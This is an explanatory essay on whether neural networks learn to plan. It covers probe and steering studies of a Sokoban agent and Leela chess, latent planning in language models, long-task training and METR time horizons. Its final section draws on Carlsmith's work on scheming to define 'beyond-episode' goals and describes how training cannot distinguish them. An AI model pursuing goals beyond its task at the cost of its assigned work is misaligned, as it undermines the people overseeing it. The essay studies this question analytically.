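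For comparison, the researchers trained the same kinds of probe on the board itself. They scored each of the five answers by its F1, which is high only if the probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The averages below are the mean of these five scores, using the best layer. Averaging this way keeps a probe from scoring well by always answering "never", which is correct for most squares.

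| What the probe sees | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the network's state | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 3×3 squares of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3×3 squares of the network's state | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The one-square comparison is a weak baseline, because a single square of the board shows only what it holds, such as a wall or a box. The 3×3 rows are more informative. Adding the neighbouring squares improves the board probes a lot but the network probes very little, so the network has already gathered at each square the information that matters for that square's future.

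The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. They often amount to a full solution early in the episode. The network seems to store its plan more as routes on the board than as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes given a layer's entire state predicted the action a set number of steps ahead only slightly better than probes given the board.

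### Are the probes reading mere correlates?

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but the network might not use it. For example, the network could represent where the boxes will end up as a by-product of estimating its return, while some other process chooses the moves.

Researchers can test this by changing the representation and watching what the agent does. Each answer's probe weights can be added directly to the network's state at a square:

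new state = old state + probe weights for the chosen answer

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without interference, it chose the short one. They then added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

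| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights sometimes worked too, so part of the effect may come from just disturbing the network, but that can't explain most of the successes. The method could also improve the agent's play. The researchers built another 200 levels that the agent normally failed because it sealed off a corridor it would need later. Writing the right step into its plan let it solve some of them.

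These were specially designed levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a stricter test on hard levels from the standard collection, using a similar network trained for 2 billion steps. Their probe for box movements changed the next push as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82% when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked, since the network often avoids pushes that would get a box stuck. For the agent's own movements, the figures were only 7% and 21%. These results partly support the objection. The box plan clearly drives behaviour, but much of what a probe detects about the agent's own path has little effect on its next move.

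When the researchers stopped forcing an inferior plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

### More time, better plans

If the agent plans by searching, more computation should improve its plans. Researchers can test this by adding "thinking steps", holding the agent still at the start of a level while its network keeps running. Over five such steps, or 15 ticks, the plan that Bush and colleagues read from the network came steadily closer to what the agent eventually did. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised their network's success rate by 4.7%.

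A more specific test used levels with a corridor. A box stands beside a target at the corridor's entrance, and pushing it onto the target earns an immediate reward but blocks the way to another box and target at the far end. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. It needed two thinking steps with 10 squares, and three with 14. This pattern fits a search that works back from the far end a few squares at a time. It is harder to see why a collection of rules of thumb would need more time for a longer corridor.

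The ability to use extra time also developed alongside the plans. Bush and colleagues examined the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. Versions whose plans the probes could read more accurately also gained more from thinking steps.

The network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained had learned to give itself extra time to plan. It had no action for standing still, but early in a level it often walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Its plan improved about 60% faster per step during these circles than at other comparable moments. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty, those agents replaced many of the circling steps with waiting. Reward training had thus taught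 the agent to accept a small immediate penalty for a better chance at the reward of 10 for finishing the same level.

### Forward from the boxes, backward from the targets

MuZero's search runs only forward from the current position. In the Sokoban network, routes appear to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, until they meet. This suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are all visible from the start.

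Bush and colleagues also found signs that the network evaluates its routes. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor where the box would have blocked the agent's way, then switched a few ticks later to a longer route that worked. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during an episode, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open up a shortcut, the network used the shortcut in only some levels. These are selected examples, so the evidence for evaluation is weaker than the evidence for the other two conditions, which comes from probes and interventions.

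Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism by examining the network's weights. Its state consists of 96 channels, each of which is a board-sized sheet of numbers. They found that 59 of these channels store future paths. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The network builds a plan in four overlapping stages:

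1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets as possible starts or ends of a route.
2. It extends each mark to the next square, forward from a box or backward from a target. It extends straight lines more strongly than turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a failed route and erase it. Another route can then grow in its place.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

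The weights that extend a route encode where a push will take a box, so the network has learned part of a model of the game. The researchers confirmed several stages by interfering with them. In one level, they made the negative numbers at a wall positive, and the plan went through the wall. In another, they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, and two competing routes stayed active together. Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

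Changing the path channels directly also steered the agent better than the probes had, with success rates of 86% for boxes and 53% for the agent's own movements. The probes had given some weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan, according to Taufeeque and colleagues. The 53% rate is still low partly because the channels for the agent's movements matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

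The mechanism gives the evaluation condition firmer support, but only in a limited sense. The network checks whether a route is possible but doesn't appear to calculate how much reward it will bring. The path channels don't record a route's length, even though every step lowers the reward. Shorter routes usually win because they connect first. In earlier work, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. That conclusion is compatible with the mechanism if routes compete square by square.

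Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. If the term fits, the goal is modest, since the process they found does little more than connect boxes to targets on the current board.

### Learned look-ahead in chess

Before the work on Sokoban's internal plans, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, and reported it in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Leela normally combines a network with a tree search, but the researchers studied the network alone, which reads a position once and proposes a move. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't.

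The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran the network on two nearly identical positions and copied its internal numbers for one square from one run into the other. If this changed the proposed move, the numbers must have carried information that mattered. Three squares mattered much more than the rest: the first move's destination, the square where the two positions differed, and the square where the player's second move would land after the opponent's reply. In one layer, the average effect of patching this last square was large enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

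Leela is weaker evidence than the Sokoban agent that reward alone can produce planning. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela's policy learns from the visit counts of a tree search, as MuZero's does. The network may therefore have learned a compressed version of that search. Jenner and colleagues also traced only the best line of play, so they showed that the network looks ahead but not that it compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, and found evidence that it considers several lines, although its look-ahead varied greatly from one position to another.

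A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move, so finding a plan inside it is not enough to predict what it will do. Sandmann and colleagues calculated which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output didn't. The signs of look-ahead were still present, but the last layers favoured safer moves over sacrifices and direct attacks. Making one late layer give less weight to the opponent's threats restored the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

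### Where the plans end

The Sokoban plans can extend far ahead. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, a probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. An agent doesn't need to train on segments that long. Bush and colleagues trained theirs on 20-step segments, using value estimates in place of later rewards, and a discount factor of 0.97 gave it an effective horizon of only 33 steps.

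But all these plans end with the current level. Both probes cover only the rest of the episode, so they couldn't have detected a plan for the next one. Such a plan also wouldn't have helped the agent, because nothing it did in one level affected which level came next. The Sokoban results show that reward training can produce planning that nobody built in, but not that this planning extends past the episode.

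But the procedure can work on puzzles much larger than those in training. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage, which accepted only one board size, and allowed 1,000 steps instead of 120. The network then solved some levels three to four times as large as any it had trained on, but it failed on long zigzag corridors once the board reached 16×16. In the later study, they strengthened the weights that extend routes, and the network solved similar levels up to 25×25. With a larger increase, it solved a 40×40 level. So the length of the training episodes doesn't fix how long a plan can be, although the researchers had to modify the network to get the longest plans.

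Other environments may favour shorter plans. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of agent on a small version of Pac-Man, in which an episode can run through several levels of up to 500 steps each. They found little sign that the network represented its path for the rest of the episode, but probes could read which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps. Ghosts that chase the player probably make longer plans less useful. The researchers also found preliminary evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, where the plan improved from layer to layer. They left open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment less orderly than a small grid.

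## Planning in context by language models

The Sokoban agent trained for 250 million steps on one kind of puzzle before it planned well. A language model can plan for a goal that first appears in its prompt, such as moving a company's records to a new database, and its parameters don't change while it works.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position use information from earlier ones. One pass through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token, which the software adds to the text before running the network again. The context is the text available to the network at any moment: the request, everything the model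 has written so far and, if the model works as an agent, the results of its actions.

When a language model's parameters are fixed, any plan it forms has to be in the text in its context or in the network's activity as it reads that text. The model can write out a plan and follow it. It can also prepare internally for words it will produce later, which researchers call latent planning. If the context contains a record of earlier attempts, the model can use it to work out which situations tend to turn out well.

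### Where the ability may come from

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote. Much of that text describes plans and their outcomes, such as recipes, project schedules, histories of military campaigns, and months of discussion about a software bug. A model predicts such text better if it represents what the people in it want to achieve and which steps remain. A single page can cover ten years, so even the short passages a model trains on can describe long plans.

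Pretraining may give a model less reason to plan its sentences than reinforcement learning does. Suppose the training text reads "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", and the model predicts "a" instead of "an". It is penalized slightly for that token, but it predicts the next one from the correct text, so its failure to look ahead does no further damage. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, cite an earlier suggestion that this weakens the pressure to plan. They suspect that reinforcement learning strengthens it, because the model has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. They didn't test either idea.

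Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining, and it works on bounded tasks. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used a method called GRPO, which they describe as widely used. The model makes several attempts at the same task, eight in their experiments, and each attempt gets a score. In the simplest version, every token in an attempt then receives the same credit:

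credit = score of the attempt − average score of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Training then gives every token in the successful attempts a credit of 0.75, which makes it more likely, and every token in the failed ones a credit of −0.25, which makes it less likely.

GRPO differs from temporal-difference learning in two ways that matter for long-range behaviour. It gives the first action of an attempt as much credit as the last, without discounting, so a reward at the end can strengthen a decision made hundreds of steps earlier. But it has no value function, so it cannot bootstrap past the end of the attempt.

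A time limit therefore works like a termination. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained an agent to reproduce the code behind research papers, which can take around 12 hours. They stopped attempts early, for example after two hours, and had another language model score the code. The agent's credit includes no estimate of what it would have achieved with more time. Preparation that would have helped in the third hour counts only if it raises the judge's score for the unfinished code.

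These are published recipes for open models, and the leading companies may train theirs differently. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, a single score at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers increasingly add scores for intermediate steps. These scores make it easier to learn within an attempt, but they don't by themselves extend the objective beyond that attempt.

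### Plans on paper

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps in one forward pass. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, gets around this limit because every later pass can read the intermediate results the model has written down. The extra computation helps much as thinking steps helped the Sokoban network, but the text also serves as memory.

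*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of tasks that need this. In Parity, the model must tell whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In Cycle, it gets a list of connections between points and must tell whether a path joins two of the points. Models that had to answer without written reasoning did little better than chance on both.

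On long tasks, a written plan can also outlast the context. Chen and colleagues distinguish the agent from its harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, carries out its actions and stores its notes. A harness can summarize old text and keep a list of remaining steps, which lets a model with a short context work on a task with a very long history, though summarizing may lose important details. They report that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. How far ahead such a system can work therefore depends partly on software that training did not change.

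### Temporal-difference learning inside a forward pass

Some networks get better at a new task as their context fills with experience of it, even though their parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. The context can span several episodes, so the agent can use what it learned in one episode in later ones.

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer could do one part of this, estimating the value of a state under a fixed policy. The network reads a table with one column for each transition, describing the state, the next state multiplied by γ, and the reward. A final column describes the state whose value the network should estimate.

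They proved that, with suitable parameters, each layer performs one TD update using all the transitions in the context:

w ← w + α × Σ [R + γ w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s)] φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that describes state s. The estimated value of s is w·φ(s), which multiplies each entry of φ(s) by the matching weight in w and adds up the products. The expression in brackets is the TD error, and Σ adds up the terms for all transitions. The weights w exist only implicitly, in the numbers passing through the network, and change from one layer to the next, so they are distinct from the network's parameters.

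The last entry in each transition's column starts as the observed reward. After each layer, it equals that transition's TD error under the current estimates. The next layer multiplies each error by the similarity between its state and the queried state, then adds the results to the estimate for the queried state. Attention is well suited to this because it already works by comparing columns and adding up their contents.

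Suppose the context for the six-cell corridor contains five separate moves to the right, one from each of cells 1 to 5, and the move from cell 5 earns the reward of 10. As before, the moves could come from five different episodes. With the same γ and step size as before and a separate entry for each cell, each layer is equivalent to one sweep, so cell 1 reaches its value of 6.561 in the fifth layer. A four-layer network would still give cell 1 a value of zero, so in a case like this the number of layers limits how far value can spread in one pass.

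The construction shows only that such parameters exist. Wang and colleagues also trained transformers on many randomly generated tasks, using ordinary TD learning and rewarding only accurate value estimates. The parameters repeatedly settled into the pattern that performs TD updates, although the same architecture can implement other methods. When a 15-layer transformer was tested on 300 random tasks, its estimates became more accurate as the context grew. The tasks had different states, rewards and policies, so the network can't have memorized the values.

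Researchers only partly understand why training arrives at this solution. For a single layer, Wang and colleagues proved that once the parameters enter a certain set, which includes the TD solution, the average update keeps them there. They didn't prove that training reaches the set. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) proves that the TD solution is a global minimizer of the pretraining loss, meaning that no other parameters achieve a lower loss. Other parameters may achieve the same loss, however, and training may not find the TD solution. The paper also proves that if the context lists every state once, with the exact probabilities of what follows, the TD solution's error approaches zero as the number of layers grows without limit.

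The result about minimizers covers Monte Carlo pretraining as well as TD pretraining. A network that learns only from observed returns could therefore bootstrap in its forward pass, even though its training method doesn't use bootstrapping.

These networks differ greatly from a language model that plans. They evaluate a fixed policy without choosing actions, use a simplified form of attention, and read tables of transitions instead of text. The proofs raise the possibility that a language model reading a log of its earlier attempts does something similar, but they are not evidence that any existing model does.

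### One word ahead, and one line ahead

Researchers have tested latent planning in language models mostly on short texts, where they can tell which later word the model should be preparing for. Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires an internal representation that causes the model both to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). Finding the future word with a probe does not establish either effect.

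Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest test, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", and has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. All the models did well when the answer was "a", the more common word, but the two smallest always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In a related test with numbers, smaller models could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog", so the errors weren't just due to a lack of knowledge.

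To find the mechanism, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity down into features that each tend to represent one concept. They found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the model had written "a" or "an". Switching these features off made models fail on sentences needing "an" that they had got right. Multiplying the features' activations by five corrected many of the sentences the models had got wrong, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features didn't help. These results meet both conditions, but only for planning one word ahead.

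Rhyming couplets require a longer plan, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues found such a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" early and wrote a second line about hunger that led up to that word.

The Qwen models that Hanna and Ameisen examined, by contrast, mostly settled on a rhyming sound without preparing for a particular word. The largest one rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words leading up to it fitted the new rhyme no better than the original line did. Some exceptions occurred over short distances, where a feature for "night" helped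 produce the whole phrase "in the night".

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) looked for where Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters store a couplet's rhyme. In ordinary text, probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. In couplets, where the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break, probes at the line break did much better. Their advantage over probes at the next position grew with model size, from 0.11 to 0.38 in the Gemma family.

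Then they replaced the network's activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at layer 33 produced the other couplet's rhyme in 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although probes could read the rhyme at the line break. Replacing the activity at the last word of the first line did switch the rhyme in those two models. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate varied between 40% and 90% across pairs, but the contrast between Gemma and the other two models is large.

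The findings on Qwen are consistent with each other. Hanna and Ameisen saw that near the end of the second line, Qwen models retrieve the rhyme from the end of the first. A model that can do this has little need to store the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui's measure counts only the final rhyme, so even the result for Gemma doesn't show that the model adapted the rest of the line to lead up to it.

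### Looking ahead through a chain of reasoning

Xu and colleagues asked how much of a longer piece of written reasoning a model represents in advance. They tested two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained with GRPO, on 12 tasks ranging from general knowledge to mathematics and logic puzzles. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on these same tasks. They then trained small networks to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning from a model's internal activity at each point in the reasoning.

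On Parity, the answer appeared only at the very end. Chance is 50%.

| Point in the reasoning | Model trained on the tasks | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |

On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the activity at the start of the reasoning partly predicted the answer. But these predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond at once, so they probably reflect a first guess more than a worked-out plan. Predictions of later tokens also got worse with distance. In the model trained on the tasks, the right token was among the top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions. Neither model reliably represented the length of its reasoning, except on tasks where the length follows from the size of the input.

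Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a myopic planning horizon. The evidence supports this well for outcomes, but less well for procedures. A model can represent how to continue without representing the answer it will reach, just as someone who counts digits one by one has a plan but doesn't know the answer until the last digit. Tokens further ahead were easier to predict on Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. The study also relies on reading information out of the models, without interventions to test which information they use.

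Models look further ahead when the next token depends on later ones. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the size of the smallest GPT-3, each on a single task. They took a model's activity from before it began to answer, compressed it into a short code, and measured how much that code revealed about the model's state at each later token. For models continuing sentences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. For models finding a path through a network of points, it persisted along the path. On short paths, the code revealed more about the second intermediate point than about the first. Working backwards from the goal would produce this pattern, though the researchers didn't test for it directly.

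They also gave the models puzzles with three paths that shared no points: two correct paths and one dead end. For short paths, the model's activity before it answered carried six to eight times as much information about the correct path it didn't take as about the dead end. For longer paths, the ratio was only 1.5 to 1.8. Training the models to predict several tokens at once instead of one made no consistent difference to these results. So the demands of the task seem to matter more than the form of the training objective, at least in these small models.

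The four studies suggest that latent planning depends on whether the next token requires it and whether the network can do the necessary computation in time. Choosing "an" requires knowing the next word, and choosing the first step of a path requires knowing where the path leads. A model doesn't need to choose a rhyme until the end of the line. Knowing the parity of a long sequence early would be useful, but the models can't compute it without writing out intermediate steps. Model size also matters, and the open models in these studies are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an old model, is stronger than the evidence from Qwen. The planning distances found in these studies are therefore not an upper limit for current systems, whose longest plans are more likely to be in their written reasoning.

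### From short problems to longer ones

A model that learns to solve short tasks might combine them to solve longer ones, as value learning combines short experiences into long routes. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *h1* with school mathematics problems. They linked the problems into chains in which each answer supplies a number for the next problem, and rewarded only the final answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. The table gives the percentage of chains solved, including chains of lengths that never occurred in training.

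| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Training on single problems improved the model's performance on them but hardly helped with chains. If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems should solve 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved about half that many. Motwani and colleagues therefore include a second factor when they model success on chains, to account for skills such as keeping track of earlier results. From their figures, this factor for two-problem chains was 0.51 before training and barely changed, to 0.49, after training on single problems, but it was 0.79 after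 training on gradually longer chains.

Starting with the longest chains failed for a different reason. The untrained model solved only 3.6% of five-problem chains, so many groups of attempts contained no success. All attempts in such a group have the same score, so each gets zero credit. In a simplified mathematical model, Motwani and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length if training starts at full length, but only linearly if the length increases gradually.

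The model solved a few chains longer than those it was trained on. It solved 3.5% of six-problem chains and 2.2% of eight-problem chains, while the original model solved none. Its advantage persisted when each model had 128 tries per chain, so the training did more than make rare successes more frequent. Some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of problems, though performance on geometry got slightly worse. The score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems, and the score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%.

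Xi and colleagues studied agents in five environments, again using Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters: an online shop, a search engine, a household, a grid world and a crafting game. Transfer within an environment was strong. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. But tasks counted as easy because an untrained model often succeeded at them, not because they were short, so this is only indirect evidence about transfer from short tasks to long ones.

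Transfer between environments was much weaker. Training in one environment raised scores there by 15 to 79 percentage points, while the average change in the other four ranged from −3.2 to +6.7 points. One model's score in the online shop fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after it trained in the grid world. The agents seem to have learned more about each environment than about planning in general. Trained agents also tended to finish sooner. In the grid world, training on easy tasks cut the 3-billion-parameter model's average from 10.8 turns to 4.2, which is efficient but gives the model little practice at sustaining a long plan.

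KLong comes closest to realistic long tasks. The agent, which has 106 billion parameters, first imitated thousands of long attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet to reproduce research papers. These attempts didn't fit into its context, so Liu and colleagues cut them into overlapping segments, each starting with the task and the notes from reading the paper. Training on these segments raised the average number of turns per attempt from 115 to 733 and the score on PaperBench, a test of the same task, from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning with gradually longer time limits then raised the score to 62.6.

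The agent learned to sustain a task longer than any single context it trained on, and it improved further through rewards on attempts that stopped early. But imitation accounts for 17.3 of the 24 points gained, and the attempts the agent imitated were already long. KLong shows that an agent can learn long tasks by training on overlapping pieces of them, but not that short tasks alone would have been enough.

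### How long a task leading models can complete

The leading models complete much longer tasks than these experiments suggest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the time human experts need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons for software tasks of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure.

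These figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved most of the tasks and few of them were long. Even after METR (2026) enlarged the collection in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account would instead raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate was more certain, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

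The same increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

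By November, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. But the growth is uneven. Models were weaker on tasks that required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees.

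This unevenness resembles what Xi and colleagues found in small models, where reward training helped most in the environment that supplied the rewards. Software can check code and mathematics, so developers can reward success there on a large scale. The leading models' time horizons of 12 hours or more don't show how much these models are extending what they learned on shorter tasks, because a time horizon measures only the finished model. One would also need to know how long the attempts in training lasted.

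## Far-reaching competence and far-reaching goals

A language model that can finish 12 hours of software work may still have no goal beyond its current task. Asking what goals it has requires a definition of "having a goal" that even the most capable agent could fail to meet.

### Two definitions

An agent has far-reaching competence for an outcome if it can make that outcome much more likely from a range of starting situations, even though reaching it takes longer than a training episode. This definition concerns only results. The hopping robot qualifies because it stays upright for thousands of times the length of an episode. The corridor agent qualifies because it reaches cell 6 from cell 1 when the time limit is removed.

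An agent has a far-reaching goal if some outcome beyond the training episode meets two conditions:

- Dependence: the agent acts as it does because of the outcome. If the outcome became impossible, or were going to happen anyway, and the agent could tell, it would act differently without further training.
- Sacrifice: the agent would give up some reward inside the episode to make the outcome more likely.

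In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls such goals "beyond-episode goals" and contrasts them with within-episode goals. A model can have a within-episode goal without having any concept of an episode. For example, it might care that its answer is honest but not care what the answer leads to, so its goal doesn't extend past the answer.

The two conditions separate three ways in which an agent can come to produce a distant outcome:

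- It wants the outcome for itself. Both conditions hold.
- It pursues the outcome as a means to reward inside the episode. Its plans may depend on the outcome, but it drops the outcome when something else brings more reward.
- It acts from habit. It responds to each situation in a way that worked in training, without representing where the responses lead, so dependence fails.

Psychologists make a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed behaviour. As *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it, a goal-directed agent selects actions by their outcomes, while habits are relatively insensitive to how valuable the outcomes are. One standard test is to make an outcome less valuable and see whether the behaviour changes.

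### Four hard cases

A chess program can look thirty moves ahead without having a far-reaching goal. If each game is one episode, its goal, checkmate, falls within that episode. The program doesn't choose moves for their effects after the game, so it wouldn't lose one game to improve its chances in the next.

A planner might draw up a ten-year plan for a town's water supply because a client asked for it today and will pay on delivery. The planner compares options by their effects in year ten, so the distant outcome shapes every choice. But the fee arrives ten years before that outcome, so it depends on the client's belief that the plan will work. Likewise, an outcome after an episode can't earn an agent reward within it, though an evaluator's expectation of that outcome can. The difference matters when the evaluator judges badly. If the plan has a flaw the client can't see, a planner who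 cares only about the fee will ignore it, while one who cares about the water supply will fix it even if that reduces the fee.

Passing up a near reward isn't enough to show that an agent has a far-reaching goal. The corridor agent passes up a reward of 2 for a 10 that it can't reach before the cutoff, which looks like sacrifice if "reward" means only what the agent receives before the cutoff. If someone removes the 10 after training and stops all further updates, the agent will still walk right, even after reaching cell 6 and receiving nothing, because its table stores a number for each move and no record of why the number is high. Its behaviour therefore fails the dependence condition. An agent that searched a model of the corridor would turn left as soon as someone corrected the model.

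A language model that plans a year ahead for whatever outcome its prompt names may meet both conditions for that outcome while it works on the prompt. Across prompts, however, it has no standing goal of bringing about any of these outcomes. Its disposition to carry out instructions may stay constant, and that could be a within-episode goal.

### Why training behaviour fits all three

Training responds to what an agent does, so it can't distinguish between agents that act the same way in every training situation. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that earns reward for collecting gold coins. It could learn to want coins in the current episode, or coins over all time. If no episode offers a chance to give up coins now for more coins later, both goals lead to the same actions and reward, as does a habit of moving towards anything that looks like a coin.

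Training works against the longer-term goal only when pursuing it lowers the model's reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes for each maths problem and cares whether the problem is ever solved. If it spends the five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it scores badly, and training makes such letters less likely. If it works on the problem instead, it scores as well as a model that cares only about solving it in the five minutes.

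Researchers have seen this kind of ambiguity in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and a coin lies at the right end. An agent trained on such levels might have learned to get the coin or to reach the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Agents trained on levels with the coin in different places went for the coin.

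### Tests that could separate them

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of experiment into a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome from another action would make that action just as good for the agent. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would stop watering if they were certain to grow anyway. The first CoinRun agent kept running to the end even with a coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for running.

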